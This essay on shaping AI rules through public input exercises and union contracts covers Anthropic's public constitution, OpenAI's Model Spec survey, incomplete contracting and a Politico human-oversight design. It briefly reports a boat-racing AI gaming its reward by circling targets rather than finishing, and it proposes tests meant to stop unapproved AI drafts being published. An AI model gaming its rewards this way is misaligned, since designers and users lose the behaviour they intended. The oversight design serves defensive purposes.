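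### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", written principles that an AI system uses to judge possible answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to help write one. The project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,002 US adults chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI because participants in a pilot without that filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

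Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After voting on 30, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and moderators then cut the list to 275.

Polis sorted voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers chose statements that both groups strongly supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. Suppose two-thirds of voters are in one group and one-third in the other. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 and gets in. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, overall support is about the same, but the statement scores 0.67 and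 is left out.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, since the smaller group could block a statement. But it protects only the groups that Polis finds in the votes. Blind people, for example, might be spread across both groups and so be unable to block a statement.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". About half the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

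The team then trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on language and math tests, but the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. It was also more likely to answer some factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

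The experiment didn't directly test whether the public model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it published a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and thanks outside reviewers. The credits don't mention a public vote.

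### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI started with its existing Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, but didn't read the Spec. A separate AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and OpenAI compared its rankings with the participants'.

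People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate the Spec's popularity, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, so it may have misunderstood what they wanted. The study reported changes to a document but, unlike Anthropic's experiment, didn't compare models trained with and without those changes.

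### Public input compared with bargaining

| Process | Who takes part | What power they have | Who settles disputes | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandinavian projects | Union members and researchers | Design proposals, backed by data agreements | Unions and employers, under those agreements | New designs and new agreements |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Votes select principles for a research model | Researchers | Anthropic decides |
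| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings lead to proposals | Internal reviewers | OpenAI decides |
| Union contract | Workers, through elected or appointed negotiators | They can refuse a deal and, in most private jobs, strike | An arbitrator | Renewal, or earlier if both sides agree |

The companies' exercises quickly reached people whom no union represents, but participants could do nothing if the company ignored them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's constitution, asks for very little by comparison. It proposes that Anthropic promise to consult the constitution's lead author and the latest Claude model on any change, and to say publicly when it overrules either.

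Bargaining also forces trade-offs, which the companies' exercises didn't. OpenAI's participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between its principles. But a union can also trade away a good AI rule for an unrelated benefit, such as a dental plan.

### Why rules for AI have gaps

A contract that covered every possible event, which economists call a complete contract, would need no one to interpret it. Almost none exist, because people can't foresee everything, some facts are too hard to prove, and drafting takes time. The parties therefore need to settle who decides cases the contract doesn't cover.

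*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers of AI systems face the same problem as people who write contracts. The paper focuses on reward functions, which score an AI system's actions during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race, but the system could earn more by circling the targets and never finishing. The paper regards such gaps between what designers reward and what they want as routine and largely unavoidable, for reasons that also apply to union contracts.

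| Reason for the gap | In a union contract | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | Actors' 2023 rules on scans didn't clearly cover replicas made from ordinary footage | The boat circles for points |
| The important fact is hard to check | Whether AI caused a layoff | Whether a self-driving car is considerate to other drivers |
| The parties expect to know more later | Writers and studios left payment for AI training to later talks | Designers release a system and adjust its rewards |
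| A third party can decide later | An arbitrator interprets "significant additional value" | The system consults a community's norms |

According to a result in the economics of contracts, the parties produce the most total value when the party whose unwritten choices affect that value most controls the decisions their contract leaves open. This supports letting an archivist decide whether AI is suitable for describing a collection, as the Michigan contract does, because it would be very hard to write down everything she considers. The result doesn't settle how to divide the gains, which is much of what unions and employers argue about.

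Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to do so. An editor who may reject any AI draft has formal authority, but if she gets forty drafts an hour, she has little real authority over them.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that moves boxes across a room. Its reward depends only on the boxes, so it knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover whose contract mentioned only the boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that her contract includes obligations nobody wrote down, and that she could lose money, her job or her reputation by ignoring them. The paper concludes that AI systems need to learn to read a community's norms as she does.

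The analogy is weaker in other respects. The paper acknowledges that people don't bargain with a machine over its rewards. Both parties to a union contract accept it in exchange for something, while an AI system's instructions usually come from one side, and the workers they affect may never see them. The paper also doubts that outside penalties would carry over to machines. An arbitrator can order a publisher to pay damages, but fining the model would be pointless.

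The vase example is less of a problem than it was in 2018, because language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text. A harder question is whose norms a model should follow when people disagree. Politico's union thought the AI reports needed editing, while the product team published them unedited. A model trained on both groups' documents could have found support for either view.

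### Turning Politico's clause into a working system

Politico's contract requires AI used in newsgathering to follow the newsroom's ethical standards and "involve human oversight". Suppose the company and the union wanted to build this rule into a new version of the tool that wrote reports for subscribers. They could start with an instruction to the model:

> Write only from the articles supplied, and link each factual statement to its source. If the articles don't answer the question, say so. Follow the Stylebook. Send every draft to the editors' queue. Never publish a draft or mark it as approved, even if someone tells you to.

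The instruction should reduce errors, but a model can fail to follow it. Oversight therefore needs an approval step in the publishing software, which would hold each draft until a named editor had opened and approved it. The model would have no password for approving drafts, and any later change to the text would cancel the approval. The software would also record who approved each draft, when, and what they changed.

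This division fits how OpenAI describes its own rules. OpenAI says the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also depends on monitoring and other safeguards. It has released test scenarios to check whether its models follow the Spec. Politico and the union could agree on similar tests and run them on a private copy of the system.

| What they test | Method | Passing result |
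|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Request reports on 50 invented lobbying groups | Every draft says the articles contain nothing about the group |
| The approval step | Try to publish 300 unapproved drafts by every available route | None gets through |
| The editors' review | Plant one error in each of 100 AI drafts and 100 reporters' articles | Editors catch about the same share in both |
| The workload | Compare approval times with the length of each draft | Editors had time to read what they approved |

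If the 300 attempts to publish are a fair sample of what could go wrong and all of them fail, the parties can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unapproved drafts would be published. The planted errors would show whether the review is more than a formality. The two sides also wouldn't have to agree on an acceptable error rate for AI, because they would compare the results with the newsroom's usual performance.

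The workload test requires only arithmetic. At 240 words a minute, an editor takes just over two minutes to read a 500-word report. An editor who approves forty such reports in an hour has spent an average of 90 seconds on each and can't have read them all, let alone checked the sources. The union could take the approval records to an arbitrator.

The tests could also distort the work. Economists have long warned that rewarding the easily measured parts of a job draws effort away from the rest. If managers judged editors by approval times, editors might leave a draft open on the screen while they did something else. Tests that use planted errors are harder to cheat on, so they should count for more than approval times.

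Turning the clause into software also changes it. "Human oversight" could mean spot checks or a review after publication, but this design requires approval of every item beforehand. Anthropic's researchers made similar choices on their own when they reworded public statements as instructions. In a unionized newsroom, the union and the company should negotiate the instruction, the approval step and the tests together. Otherwise the company's engineers would decide what the clause means, at least until someone filed a grievance. The union would also need notice of later changes, since a manager could remove a sentence from the instruction in seconds.

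### Why a no-replacement clause can't become model behavior

McClatchy's contract in Washington and Idaho bars the company from using AI to replace staff. Suppose someone asks a model to summarize a recording of a city council meeting. The request might come from a reporter who attended and wants to check her notes, or from an editor whose council reporter lost her job last week. The wording, the recording and a good answer could be identical in both cases. The second use would breach the contract because of the publisher's staffing decision, which the model has no access to.

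Instructing a model to refuse any task that would replace a worker wouldn't work, because the request alone wouldn't show whether the task would do so. The model would either refuse a reporter who wanted help with their own work, or rely on whatever an editor said about the newsroom. Access to personnel files wouldn't solve this, because the files wouldn't show whether AI or a lack of money caused a layoff.

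AI can also replace a worker even when no single request or answer can be identified as the cause. If AI saves each of ten reporters a tenth of their time, the publisher may decide it needs only nine.

The clause therefore has to bind the employer, through staffing levels, severance or limits on who may do certain work. Software can still supply evidence. For example, a record showing that AI wrote 60 council reports in the three months after a layoff would help the union's case considerably.

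Some other clauses cover things an AI system can do itself, such as labeling AI-written text, leaving off a reporter's name, or refusing to generate an actor's voice without a consent form on file. Others cover things it can't ensure, such as a studio paying a writer properly or a hospital filling a vacancy. Most of the protections that matter to workers who fear losing their jobs are of this second kind, so people would still have to enforce the main part of these contracts even if the model were perfectly obedient.

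### Who is missing from the negotiations

Only 11.2% of US wage and salary workers have union representation, so writing AI rules through union contracts would leave out nearly everyone else. These contracts could influence nonunion employers, but there is less pressure to copy a good AI rule than to match pay. When unions were stronger, nonunion employers raised wages to compete for workers (Sherer and McNicholas 2026, *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*). Job seekers can easily compare pay, but few will know whether a company lets software score its staff.

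Customers don't take part in bargaining, and they may want different things from AI than staff do. Public input could help. For example, a newspaper might ask a sample of readers what labels and corrections they expect on AI stories, and the union and the employer could consider the results when they negotiate. Rules that protect people's basic rights still shouldn't depend on a contract that those people can't enforce.

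Freelancers are often in a worse position than customers, because AI may take their work while the contract protects only staff. A newspaper that promised not to replace its reporters with AI could still stop buying freelance articles. In the US, independent contractors who bargain together over pay may also break antitrust law. States can make exceptions, as Massachusetts did in 2024 and California did in 2026 when they created bargaining systems for rideshare drivers, whose work depends heavily on an app's decisions.

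### The developer, the calendar and the experts

A union contract binds the employer, but another company usually makes the AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that reliance on proprietary systems can limit what employers and workers' representatives are able to inspect. The data and expertise needed for an inspection may be spread among several suppliers. If a supplier refuses to hand over records, the employer can't give them to the union.

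Still, developers leave many choices to their customers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how Claude's constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of the businesses that build on the model, and ranks those businesses' instructions above those of the people using it. OpenAI has a similar order. A nurse typing into a hospital's AI tool therefore has the least authority over it. But if her union's contract determines the hospital's instructions to the model, she and her colleagues gain influence over instructions that rank above their own. They can't change the developer's own rules this way. To do that, employers would have to use their buying power, for instance by refusing to sign with a supplier that won't allow independent tests or give notice before it replaces the model.

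Contracts also change slowly. OpenAI tries to describe the behavior it wants from its models up to about three months ahead, while the Hollywood contracts signed in 2026 run for four years. The parties can partly address this by putting lasting principles in the contract and technical details in an appendix that they review every six months. If the old rule stays in force when a review fails, the union can refuse to update it. If the employer can instead do as it likes, it has little reason to agree to anything.

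The employer also generally knows more about the system. *Collective Constitutional AI* says Anthropic's team might not have managed to train a model with the company's own method without close help from the people who invented it. A local union can't match that knowledge, but it can ask who approves the output and run the tests in the Politico example without training a model. It does need someone who can tell when an answer is evasive. Since 2021, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess AI, and the employer pays.

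### Proposals to extend bargaining

Many of these weaknesses come from American labor law, and most proposals to fix them come from organizations that favor unions. Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) argues that strengthening workers' power generally is a better way to govern workplace technology than a separate rule for each tool. The Economic Policy Institute supports the PRO Act, a bill that could increase coverage by making it easier to form unions and penalizing employers that break labor law. But the bill's main provisions, as listed in Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, don't include a duty to bargain over the choice of an AI system, and the bill leaves out sector-wide bargaining.

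The main attraction of sector-wide bargaining over AI is that a company couldn't undercut its competitors by dropping human review. A group of employers would also have more influence over developers than a single hospital or newspaper. Current US law makes sector-wide bargaining difficult. Sherer and McNicholas explain that unions can propose joint talks with several employers but can't insist on them, and that a comprehensive system would need federal legislation. A smaller reform would let workers choose a bargaining unit covering several employers unless an employer could show a compelling reason against it.

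Joint bargaining already exists where employers accept it. In June 2026, building workers in New York City ratified a contract that covers 34,000 people at more than 3,500 apartment buildings. The contract is an example of joint bargaining but not of AI rules.

The first argument against sector-wide bargaining is that a mistake in a rule affects everyone in the sector. If the large newspaper chains and their unions agreed that an editor must approve every AI-written item, a two-person website that publishes automated high school sports scores might have to close, although its readers could easily tolerate an occasional wrong score. Large companies could even welcome such a rule because it would burden new competitors. An exemption for small publishers or low-risk items would help, but it would also give chains a reason to move work into small subsidiaries.

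Sherer and McNicholas, who support sector-wide bargaining, note that most workers under a sector-wide agreement would benefit without joining the union or having a say in its decisions, and that such systems become fragile when unions are weak. A rule negotiated in Washington by people who have never used a hospital's scheduling software would also lack much of the practical knowledge that makes bargaining useful. Sherer and McNicholas would therefore combine sector-wide minimums with local talks.

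State or city standards boards are easier to create. On them, representatives of workers and employers recommend rules for an industry, and the government usually decides whether to adopt them. A board could also include patients or readers, who have no place in ordinary bargaining. But politicians normally appoint the members, and workers don't vote on the result. That makes a board more like the companies' public input exercises than a union contract, although its rules could have the force of law.

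A British think tank also proposes that employers be legally required to consult workers before adopting AI, according to Developments Today's *AI at work is becoming a power question*. They could consult through existing unions, worker representatives on company boards, or a new consultative body, which would extend the right to be consulted to people without a union. Consultation leaves the decision with the employer, as Kaiser's task force does. Congress could go further and make the decision to introduce AI a mandatory subject of bargaining. Unions would then no longer have to argue over whether an AI purchase resembled the outsourcing in the Fibreboard case.

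Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that such constraints can also help companies by encouraging them to invest in workers' skills and judgment instead of replacing them. Employers would answer that they need to move quickly and sometimes secretly. In 1981, the Supreme Court accepted this as a reason to limit bargaining. Software also changes constantly, so a duty to bargain over every update could delay a security fix or an improvement that prevents medical errors.

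A narrower duty to bargain would avoid most of that harm. It could apply only to systems that evaluate, schedule or discipline workers or do a substantial part of their jobs. Talks could be limited to perhaps 60 days, with an exception for urgent fixes. An employer could still negotiate for 60 days, reach a deadlock and start using the system, unless the workers could strike or ask an arbitrator to settle the terms.
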